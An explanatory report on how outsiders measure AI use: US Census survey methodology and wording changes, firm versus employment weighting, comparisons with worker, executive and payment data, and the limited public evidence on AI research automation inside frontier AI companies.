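# How well outsiders can see where AI is used, in businesses and inside AI companies

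## What outsiders would need to see, and who holds the information

Anyone can look up how many American businesses say they use artificial intelligence. The US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and posts the answers online. In the round that closed on 1 November 2026, 24.2% said yes, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes downloading the spreadsheet and having an AI model redraw a chart of AI use by firm size.

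Outsiders cannot look up how much of the research at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is now done by AI models. The companies publish some figures, but each decides what to count and when to publish. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that what outsiders know depends almost entirely on these patchy, voluntary releases.

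### Terms

Enterprise AI adoption means that businesses and other organisations use AI in their work, whether management chose the tool or staff started using it on their own. A law firm that buys a contract-review system has adopted AI, and so has one whose junior lawyers paste clauses into ChatGPT without asking anyone.

A developer builds an AI model and a deployer puts it to use. If a bank answers its customers with a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are also deployers because their own staff use these models.

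That second role is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before its public release and sometimes without one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. The paper defines internal deployment more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. That definition would exclude Anthropic engineers' use of Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic also sells, so the wider definition is more useful.

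AI research automation means using AI systems to do the engineering and research that produces better AI systems. This work includes coming up with ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI's part in any of these steps, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that do every step. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments (practice tasks for training future models), far more than he could have built himself.

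AI research acceleration is an increase in how fast AI capabilities improve. If a developer's models gain as much in one year as they used to gain in two, progress has become twice as fast. Automation can cause this, but so can more computing power or more staff. A company can also automate much of its research without speeding up much. If models write all the code but people still have to devise the research programmes and operate the data centres, progress is limited by how fast those people work. Toner and colleagues describe this possibility, but they define automated research as any use of AI that accelerates progress. It is better to define automation and acceleration separately, because otherwise one cannot ask whether automation made progress faster.

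In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In the full form, for example, a model would design and train its replacement, which would then design and train the next one, with no person choosing the experiments. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for that full form and treats it as possible in the near future.

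### What a full picture would contain

To fully understand an organisation's use of AI, outsiders would need to know who uses it, for which tasks, how intensively, with how much human review, and with what effect.

Even the question of who uses AI is hard to answer, because "using AI" can mean different things. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, imagines one business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for, and another that has only automated its customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, deals with this by separating three layers: whether the firm uses AI at all, in which business functions, and for which of its workers' tasks.

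How much people use AI is a separate question from whether they use it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of them regularly used AI, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. A yes-or-no question would count such an executive the same as a programmer who works with AI all day.

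Outsiders would need to know how closely people review AI's work, because a count of tasks doesn't show who is in charge of them. Two companies might both have AI write most of their code, but an engineer might read every line at one while the other puts the code into its product unreviewed. For AI companies, Chan and colleagues would track which actions a model may take without anyone's approval, and what share of AI-produced code and analysis turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people checked it.

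The effects of AI use are even harder to see. They include output, jobs and mistakes in an ordinary business, and in an AI company also how fast new capabilities arrive and whether safety research keeps up. Chan and colleagues note that it is not even clear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, including several that track money and hardware, such as computing as a share of research spending, how a company divides its computing between activities, and the number of researchers. A company that hands work to models should spend more on running them and, in time, relatively less on people. But none of these measures is much use alone. Computing's share of the budget also rises if a company trains larger models with the same staff, and headcount may lag because a company can sideline researchers well before it stops employing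 them. Toner and colleagues would add the gap between the best model inside the company and the best one on sale, since a company that gains a lot from using a model in its own research has a reason to hold it back. The measures are more useful in combination. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions might be fine, but Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

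Better data would show how AI is used now, but it might not settle disagreements about the future. The Georgetown workshop included people who expect research automation to accelerate rapidly and people who expect it to stall, and both groups could explain away evidence against their view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, one side could attribute this to limited general intelligence and the other to a lack of good software tools.

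### Who holds each piece

Workers know which tasks AI did and whether anyone checked the result. Managers know what the firm bought and what rules it set, but can know much less about how AI is actually used. In the Census round before the one quoted above, 9.6% of businesses said they did not know whether they used AI. The figure then rose to 13.9%, but the Bureau had just replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire under an executive order, so the later number, unlike the earlier one, may partly reflect confusion about the name. Because of gaps like these, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the San Francisco Fed, draws on separate surveys of firms, individuals and senior leaders.

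Vendors have logs of what customers send to their models and how often, but they generally cannot tell what a customer did with the answer or whether a person read it first. Payment companies have less detailed records, which show that a business paid for an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses this kind of evidence. Free tools leave no payment record. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small-business owners, 73% of those who use AI either relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The published figure does not show how many of them paid nothing.

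A frontier AI company employs and manages people who use its AI, and it also supplies that AI, so it could in principle gather most of the information about its own use. Some of that information already exists. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence on which Anthropic relied: its own sets of research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use its models. Anthropic published only summaries of the results.

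Regulators have the information that companies must give them by law, plus whatever companies choose to share. The law requires companies to disclose little about research automation. Toner and colleagues found that neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, does much to bring out indicators of research automation. Some workshop participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. Officials may therefore know more than the public does, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

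### Three reasons why a use stays invisible

Outsiders may not see a use of AI because nobody recorded it, because somebody recorded it but did not disclose it, or because somebody disclosed it but hardly anyone noticed. Each of these problems has a different remedy.

Unrecorded use is common in small firms. About 74% of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees use the technology, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The lack of a policy doesn't prove that use goes unrecorded. But if an employee at such a firm drafts a price quotation in a free chatbot, the firm's books won't show it, and any log the vendor keeps may not identify the employer. A disclosure law wouldn't reveal this use, because the firm has nothing to disclose, so someone would have to ask the employee.

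Anthropic provides an example of AI use that is recorded but not publicly disclosed. In 2026 it let METR examine internal data and interview staff about how much AI was speeding up its research, but kept the right to redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's own account of the risks from automated R&D also has a private and a public version, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had secured the right to say that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

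Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He still defended them in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason concerns the same danger that leads people to ask for the information.

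Outsiders can also miss information that is already public. OpenAI has announced that it aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, yet Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that in many circles outside the industry this prospect was "almost unheard of". That was their impression, and they cite no poll. Specialists seem to miss things too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings on Anthropic surprised so many people, since Anthropic had reported a substantial speed-up six weeks earlier in the technical document for a new model. Those people may have overlooked the document, or they may have read it and not believed a company's estimate of itself, which would arguably be reasonable.

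### Why visibility matters for oversight

Voters and legislators can react only to uses they know of. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary, criticizes policymakers for debating chatbots and deepfakes while the most capable systems are hidden in private laboratories, but it gives no count of bills or hearings as evidence. Stix and colleagues raise a more concrete concern about testing. The public usually learns about a model's capabilities when a company releases it or soon after, but it is unclear whether anyone tests models for internal use as thoroughly as released ones. Internal models might also run with weaker safeguards, since safeguards often reduce capability somewhat and there are no outside customers to complain. Stix and colleagues admit that this is speculation because there is so little public evidence.

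The other worry is that outsiders would find out too late. Participants in the Georgetown workshop considered a scenario in which research speeds up enormously inside AI companies but has few outward effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world. By then a legislature would have little time to act. Participants disagreed widely about how likely this is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and worth preparing for.

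Not all of this information has to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the sensitive measures to governments confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry, which would partly meet McCandlish's objection. But this would help regulators more than voters, who couldn't judge whether the regulator had responded sensibly to the figures without seeing them.

### The channels

Outsiders learn about AI use in ordinary businesses from several sources. Government statisticians survey firms about whether they use AI, other researchers survey workers and executives, and payment companies count the firms that buy AI products. AI companies publish usage reports, based on their own records, about how customers use their products. Some organisations that use AI are also legally required to disclose it.

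Outsiders can learn how AI companies use AI themselves from what the companies publish about automating their research, what outside evaluators such as METR find when a company gives them access, and what laws and stock-market rules require the companies to disclose. Most people read none of this material and depend on journalists and politicians to relay it.

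## How government surveys count businesses that use AI

The Census Bureau's AI adoption rate comes from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a short online questionnaire about sales, hiring, prices and, since autumn 2023, AI. The latest rate is 25.0%, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that republishes the Bureau's results. The rate was about 10% in October 2025. Nearly half of the increase since then came between two consecutive survey rounds, when the Bureau changed a few words in the question.

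### From the sample to the percentage

The survey covers American businesses that have employees and take in at least $1,000, so it leaves out freelancers without staff. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) lists other exclusions, including farms, railroads, the Postal Service, religious organisations and government bodies.

Each year the Bureau draws a completely new sample of about 1.2 million businesses, taking the same percentage from each sector and state, and divides it into six panels. Every two weeks a different panel gets the questionnaire, so each business gets it once every twelve weeks.

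Two consecutive rounds therefore question different businesses, so small changes in the rate between them mean little. In Kent Applied's table, the rate is 18.9% for the two weeks to 25 January 2026, 17.5% for the next two and 18.2% for the two after that. The dip is more likely to come from a slightly different mix of firms answering in early February than from one in thirteen AI users stopping and half of those resuming two weeks later. An average over six rounds is steadier because it covers every panel once.

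The Census Bureau selects businesses by employer identification number, a tax number, and sends each one a login by letter or email. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* tells recipients not to share the login but doesn't specify who in the business should fill in the form. In a firm of five, that person is probably the owner, who can see what everyone is doing. In a firm of a thousand, it might be someone in accounts, who would have to guess what the marketing department did last week. Respondents can answer the AI question "yes", "no" or "do not know".

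Answering the survey is voluntary. It takes about nine minutes, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a paper by the Bureau's economists, reports that some 117,000 businesses responded between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of about 10%.

The question asks about the previous two weeks. People can remember two weeks fairly well, but a firm that uses AI only for its quarterly report will usually answer no. The Census Bureau considered a monthly period and planned to ask test participants about it, according to its *Generic Information Collection Request*, but in autumn 2026 the question still asked about two weeks.

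A second question asks whether the business expects to use AI in the next six months, which gives a rough check on the first. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that use had reached about that level by the end of June. Expectations were less accurate in 2023. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed, a technology news site, businesses in the third quarter of that year expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Expectations were accurate again at the end of 2025, when over 20% of firms expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that firms answer the two questions consistently, though they could still be misreading both in the same way.

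The Bureau then weights the answers. Suppose it invites one in thirty businesses of some kind, so that each stands for thirty. If only a tenth of those reply, each reply has to stand for three hundred. The Bureau makes this correction for silence twice, first within each state and size class and then within each sector and size class. The published rate is

*adoption rate = (sum of the weights of firms that answered yes) ÷ (sum of the weights of all firms that answered the question).*

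Firms that answered "do not know" stay in the bottom half of the fraction, so they lower the rate just as a "no" does.

The correction has two weaknesses. It uses only three size classes, and the top one starts at 20 employees, so the weights won't compensate if companies with 25,000 employees reply less often than those with 25. It also doesn't adjust for the possibility that tech-friendly firms are more willing to fill in an online form. The Census Bureau calculates a margin of error for each estimate (1.645 standard errors either way, for 90% confidence), but this covers only chance variation in which firms are sampled, and the Bureau warns that standard errors don't measure systematic bias.

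### Counting firms or counting employees

The headline rate is firm-weighted, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with thirty thousand. Economists often also calculate an employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees and can differ greatly from the headline rate.

Take an invented economy of 100 firms.

| Firms | Employees in each | Share using AI | Firms using AI | Employees at those firms |
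|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 17% | 15.3 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 50 | 25% | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| **100** | **2,850 in total** | | **18.3** | **1,176.5** |

About 18% of the firms use AI, but those firms employ 1,176.5 of the 2,850 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is about 41%. Both figures are correct. The first is the share of businesses, most of them tiny, that use AI, and the second is the share of workers whose employer uses it.

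The second figure counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, but it is easy to misread as the share of employees who use AI themselves. If only ten of the thousand people at the large firm that answered yes used AI, all thousand would still count. The employment-weighted rate is also much more sensitive to a few big firms. If that large firm stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall from 18% to 17%, while the employment-weighted rate would fall from 41% to 6%.

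### The change of question

Until October 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau meant this to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A furniture maker should therefore have answered yes if it designed chairs with AI, but no if it only used AI to write advertisements. The line is harder to draw for a law firm, since an email to a client is arguably part of the service.

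In 2025 the Bureau tested questions for a longer AI supplement that would go beyond production. It used cognitive interviews, in which people work through a draft form while an interviewer asks how they understand each question and where they get their answers. The Bureau planned up to 30 interviews in two rounds, mostly with firms that had already reported using AI. That is enough to catch confusing wording but far too few to estimate how many firms would change their answer.

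The tests ended on 20 June 2025. The Census Bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), which asked the White House budget office to approve the final form, lists the resulting edits but not the participants' comments. The Bureau split an old question about applications and technologies into two, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, to make the concepts clearer. It also adjusted some wording and estimated the response time at 20 minutes.

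The Bureau also changed the regular question when it sent out the supplement on 17 November 2025. The new wording covers AI use "in any of its business functions", which includes the furniture maker's advertisements. The reported rate of AI use rose from about 10% under the old wording to 17.3% in the first round under the new one.

Hardly any of that jump of about seven percentage points can be real growth. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Dror Poleg fitted a trend to the old series and found it rising by 4.4 percentage points a year from August 2024, though he calls the exact turning point exploratory. At that pace, the rate would have risen by about two thirds of a point in the eight weeks between the last old round and the first new one, a gap caused by a government shutdown. The Bureau kept its sampling and weighting methods unchanged when it resumed the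 survey, so the change in the question is the likely cause of the jump.

Answers to the two questions aren't comparable, so there are now two series, one ending in early October 2025 and the other beginning in mid-November. A chart that joins them shows a false jump in AI use by American businesses.

### How the old series came to look flat

Results from the old question last made news when The Economist reported that business use of AI was flat or falling, in an article that also ran in Mint as *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. The Economist estimated that the employment-weighted rate had dropped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at businesses with more than 250 employees, and concluded that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy".

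The figures covered AI use in September. They were due on 9 October 2025, but the shutdown delayed their release until 20 November. By then, the Bureau had been asking the broader question for three days, although it didn't announce the change until 3 December, according to Willison.

The dip reported by The Economist had already appeared in a similar chart that Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published in September 2025. When Willison redrew that chart, the rate for the largest firms peaked at around 14% in July and fell to about 12% in August. But Allen found that the firm-weighted rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Both findings can be true because the firm-weighted rate mostly reflects small firms, while the dip was in a measure dominated by large ones.

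Large companies may not have been cutting back on AI at all. The Bureau doesn't oversample them, so each round includes relatively few, and a handful of different answers can move the employment-weighted rate a lot. The Bureau also replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, about when the decline began. The timing may be a coincidence, but because different firms were now answering, the decline is weak evidence that companies changed their behaviour.

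The narrow wording also seems to have missed more AI use at large firms than at small ones. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026. The rate for all firms rose from 10% to 18%. The gap is possibly because large companies have departments for marketing, personnel and computing, and the old question left out most of what those departments do. These figures don't prove that large firms' use of AI in production held steady in the summer of 2025, but they do mean that The Economist judged demand for AI by the measure that missed the most use.

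### The latest rates, by size and sector

Since then use at the largest firms has gone up. The averages below, from Willison's chart, cover the six rounds to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms are slightly more likely to use AI than firms in the next size group, and from there the rate rises with size. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau found an increase in AI use only among firms with at least 20 employees, and fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees were using AI.

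The latest sector figures that the Census Bureau has written up are from the round that ended on 3 May 2026, when the national rate was 19.8%. The rate was 39.7% in information, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. None of these had changed significantly since December, although the national rate was edging up. Kent Applied's table for the two weeks to 1 November gives a newer figure for health care and social assistance of 25.3%, almost the same as the national rate at the time.

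The sector figures leave out many of the biggest companies, because a business that operates in more than one sector counts in the national total but not in any sector's. A retailer that also runs a bank, for example, wouldn't affect the figure for either industry.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, which complicates the national rate of 25.0%. The new name, "Super Intelligence", and the rise in "do not know" answers that came with it drew most of the attention, but the examples also changed. The earlier question listed techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, while the new one lists uses, such as data analysis, marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. A shop owner who has never heard of natural language processing may well recognise "marketing", so the new examples could raise the rate while the new name lowers it.

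In the first round after the change, the share of firms answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK. Among firms that gave a definite answer, it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Some of the newly unsure firms were presumably non-users that would otherwise have said no, which would push the 28.1% figure up. The next round's 25.0% is the highest rate so far, but it's too early to separate growth from the effect of the wording.

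### What the supplement added

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the Bureau sent its longer AI questionnaire to all six panels and pooled the answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a firm-weighted rate of 18% and an employment-weighted rate of 32%. The second rate is higher because, as in the invented economy, large firms are more likely to use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it.

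The supplement covered 15 business functions, and about 57% of the American firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45%), and information technology (41%). Production, which the regular question had covered for two years, was among the least common, along with distribution and sourcing.

A separate question asked about employees' use of AI. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* quotes part of it: "any work-related tasks that support business functions". Workers used AI in this way in 23% of firms, while the business itself used AI in 18%. So at least 5% of firms reported that their staff used AI for work but the business did not. Weighted by employment, the figures are 41% and 32%, which raises that minimum to 9%.

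These answers look contradictory, since using AI for a task that supports a business function should count as using it in that function. Respondents seem to have taken "this business" to mean official use, such as a tool the firm had bought or approved. If a receptionist used a free chatbot to tidy up letters, the firm could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The Bureau's economists also found firms that used AI although their workers did not. Such a firm might have an automated chat assistant on its website that no employee uses. The economists take these two patterns as evidence that AI spreads through firms both from the top down and from the bottom up.

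The rewritten question still misses some informal use. The employee question captures more of it, but it is in the supplement, which the Bureau has run only twice. The Bureau has proposed repeating the supplement with small changes, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey*. Until then, the Bureau is updating only the narrower measure, every two weeks.

Where workers used AI, the main purposes were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). About two thirds of firms said AI only helped people with their existing tasks and didn't replace any tasks or create new ones. Only 2% said it had reduced their number of employees.

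### The European survey and the projection of 34%

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms' use of information technology in 32 countries. Firms report whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. The list includes machine learning, speech recognition and image recognition. The survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees.

In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the economist Alexander Bick and his co-authors compared the two surveys to explain why American firms appeared to use AI less than European firms, even though American workers report using it more than European workers do. They argue that the old American question produced most of the gap between firms because it asked only about AI use in production. Among EU firms that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it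 in marketing and sales and 31% in organising the business.

The European data make it possible to estimate how many American firms would report using AI if asked a broader question. For every European country, the data include both the share of firms that use AI in production and the share that use it for any purpose. The two shares rise and fall together, and the second is on average five times the first. In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods or services. If the European pattern held, about 34% would have been using it for some purpose, roughly the same share as in the Netherlands.

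The Bureau then broadened its question and got 17%. This confirmed that the wording mattered, but 17% was half of what the European pattern implied, and it came more than half a year later, when the share should have been higher. Bick and his co-authors point out in a note that the same method, applied to the 10% figure from October 2025, gives 45.4%.

They consider two reasons for the remaining gap. One is that Eurostat leaves out very small firms, but they find that excluding those firms from the American data makes little difference. This is consistent with the figures by size, in which firms with 10 to 19 employees use AI about as much as firms with fewer than five.

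Their other possible explanation is that a list of eight named technologies may remind a firm of uses, such as software that reads its invoices, that it wouldn't think of when asked a general question with a few examples. They cite the Bureau's two AI supplements, which asked in more detail and found more use. That is fair evidence that lists help, but in the second supplement the effect looks too small. The employee question raised the rate to 23%, about a third of the way from 17% to 34%. Counting every firm that answered yes about either the business (18%) or its workers (23%) would give 34% only if just 7% of all firms answered yes to both. More than half of the firms that answered yes about the business would then have no workers who use AI, which is hard to believe when the leading uses are marketing and strategy.

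A third possibility is that the 34% was too high. In Europe, a firm can report using AI for production, marketing or other purposes, so AI-written advertisements count as marketing. The old American survey asked only about production, so a firm that used AI in its marketing may have answered yes to report that use.

The supplement supports this reading. Production was among the least common functions, so the share of AI-using firms that used AI for it must have been below the 41% that used AI for information technology. That means under about 7.4% of all firms (41% of 18%), and probably well under, used AI in production. Yet about 10% had answered yes to the production question only weeks before. Some of them were apparently counting other uses, and multiplying their answers by five would then count those uses several times. The comparison is imperfect because the supplement's categories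 may divide services differently from the old question.

Bick and his co-authors conclude that the apparent disconnect between firms and workers was "mostly illusory". The change from 10% to 17% supports part of that conclusion, but it doesn't justify treating 34% as the true rate for early 2025. Even by November 2026, the measured rate was only 25%. The Bureau could test their explanation by giving the European list to a random half of one panel. For now, if a European country has a higher adoption rate than the United States, readers can't tell how much of the gap reflects a difference in actual AI use.

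### What a count of firms leaves out

Even if the Bureau words its question well, a yes doesn't show how intensively a firm uses AI. The supplement's count of functions doesn't either, because a firm that uses AI for a few minutes in each of six functions would have a higher count than one that uses it all day in a single function.

The survey also reveals little about how independently the AI works. The supplement asked firms whether AI helped with tasks or took them over, and 71% of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. But the answers don't show whether a person still checks the AI's work on those tasks.

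The survey can miss AI inside other software because the respondent has to know that it's there. The Bureau's definition of AI is broad enough to include predictive analytics and text analytics, so an accounting package that flags unusual payments may well qualify, but the person filling in the form may think of it only as the accounting package. Some businesses say they don't know whether they use AI, and others may answer no without realising that they do. This error could grow as suppliers build AI into more ordinary programs, and the survey would then understate use by more each year.

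The survey tells outsiders almost nothing about AI use inside AI companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic is sampled and replies, it counts as one firm, or as a few if it has several tax numbers. Outsiders can't find its answer, because federal law forbids the Census Bureau to release anything that would identify a business. If the company has offices in more than one state, it isn't counted in California's total. It would answer "yes" both in 2023, when its engineers were trying out early coding assistants, and in a year when models did most of its research. Weighting by employment wouldn't help, because AI companies employ few people compared with a supermarket chain, and a company that replaced half its staff with its own models would have half as much weight in the figures.

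## Why workers, executives and payment records give different figures

In late 2025, about 18% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Around the same time, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 46.6% of one payment company's business customers were paying for AI. Executives' answers implied that 78% of employees worked at firms that used it. Much of the difference arises because the figures count different things, but some of it depends on who agrees to answer and how they understand the question.

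The workers' figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish the results each quarter as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, create text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. According to an earlier paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the survey uses the same core questions and timing as the government's monthly employment survey, and its results are benchmarked to national figures for employment and earnings.

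The executives' figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs every month. Yotzov and colleagues combined its results with answers to the same questions from executives in Britain, Germany and Australia.

The payment figure comes from Ramp, which provides businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software. Ramp (2026) counts how many of its customers paid for an AI product each month.

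| | RPS | SBU | Four-country survey | Ramp's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Respondent** | Workers | Executives at US firms | Executives at US, British, German and Australian firms | None; Ramp reads payment records |
| **Sample** | 5,000–6,000 adults, including some without jobs | 1,032 firms | Nearly 6,000 firms, including the SBU's | More than 85,000 Ramp customers |
| **Question** | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Which of seven kinds of AI technology does your business use? | Same as the SBU | Did the business pay for an AI product? |
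| **Period** | None stated | "Currently" | "Currently" | One month |
| **Weighting** | To represent working-age adults | By number of employees | By number of employees, except in Australia | Each customer counts once |
| **Late 2025** | 40.7% | 78% | 69% | 46.6% |
| **Latest** | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) | 78% (November 2025) | 69% (November 2025 to January 2026) | 55.9% (September 2026) |

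Yotzov and colleagues describe the 69% as the share of firms that use AI, but it averages national rates that were calculated differently. The American (78%), British (71%) and German (65%) rates are weighted by employment, while the Australian rate (59%) isn't. The average also weights each country by its number of responses, so Germany, with about 2,500, has more influence than the much larger United States. By coincidence, the SBU's American rate is also 69.4% when each firm in its sample counts equally.

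### Who answers

Workers can describe their own use of AI but may know little about the rest of the firm. Executives know what the firm has bought and what it plans, and Yotzov and colleagues argue that they are well placed to describe how it uses AI. The Atlanta Fed recruits executives for its survey by telephone, checks their identities and doesn't pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of groups such as executives can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents in the worst case the paper cites.

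Executives may still overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen, whose Federal Reserve note compares the RPS, the SBU and the Census survey, suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. But about nine in ten of the executives in the four countries said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. They would probably have claimed some effect if they had wanted to impress the central bank.

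Executives who join such a panel might also run unusual firms. Yotzov and colleagues tested this by comparing ten years of sales and employment at their American and British respondents' firms with national figures, and the two moved closely together. This is good evidence that the firms grow like the rest of the economy, but weaker evidence that their use of AI is typical, because a firm can grow at an average pace and still be unusually keen on new technology.

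News reports sometimes present shares of workers as shares of firms. MHL News, a trade publication, reported that 43% of businesses with two to nine employees used AI for work tasks, compared with 59% of businesses with 100 to 249. But the article was based on a survey of workers, so these must be the shares of workers at businesses of those sizes who use AI.

### What counts as use

A single poll can produce very different adoption rates, depending on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026) reports that in a Gallup poll of 23,717 American employees, 50% said they used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 28% at least a few times a week and 13% daily.

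The RPS question sets no minimum either, but follow-up questions show how often people use AI. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day. Occasional use makes a bigger difference in a survey of small businesses described in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, where 88% had used AI at some point but only 44% used it frequently.

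The executives' question covers many more technologies than the workers' question. Its list includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, as well as text generation. A factory with a robotic arm can count as a user even if nobody there uses a chatbot. In the SBU, 54% of employees worked at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so the other 24 points of the 78% come from firms that used only other kinds of AI. The 54% is a fairer comparison for the workers' 41%, although some of those other firms may use AI to create images, which the RPS would count as generative AI.

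Executives and workers report using AI for similar amounts of time. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that American executives average 1.7 hours a week, while about 3,000 American employees in a separate survey averaged 1.8 hours. The executives' figure is rough because they chose from ranges. The researchers counted everyone in the top range, "more than 5 hours", as 7.5 hours, so an executive who used AI for thirty hours counted the same as one who used it for six.

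### How much weighting explains

Allen thinks the most important reason the surveys disagree is that they use different units and samples. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. These firms make up 90% of Census respondents but only 38% of SBU respondents, and the published SBU rate gives large firms even more weight. Since large firms use AI more, the SBU's rate, which comes from executives, should be higher than the Census rate.

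Weighting the answers to the Census Bureau's AI supplement by employment, as the SBU does, raised the rate of AI use from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. The surveys ran at about the same time, so growth in AI use can't explain much of the rest.

The other 46 points must come mainly from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Census question covers the past two weeks and gives a few examples, while executives pick the technologies their firm "currently" uses from a list. Allen adds that businesses may have come to think the Census survey is only about substantial use, as the Bureau originally intended. Respondents' lack of knowledge explains less of the gap. About 10% to 11% of businesses in the Census survey didn't know whether they used AI, and even if all of them used it, the firm-weighted rate would rise only to about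 29%.

The executives' 54% for language models is higher than the workers' 41% because it is weighted by employment, so it also counts employees who don't use AI themselves.

### Unusual samples

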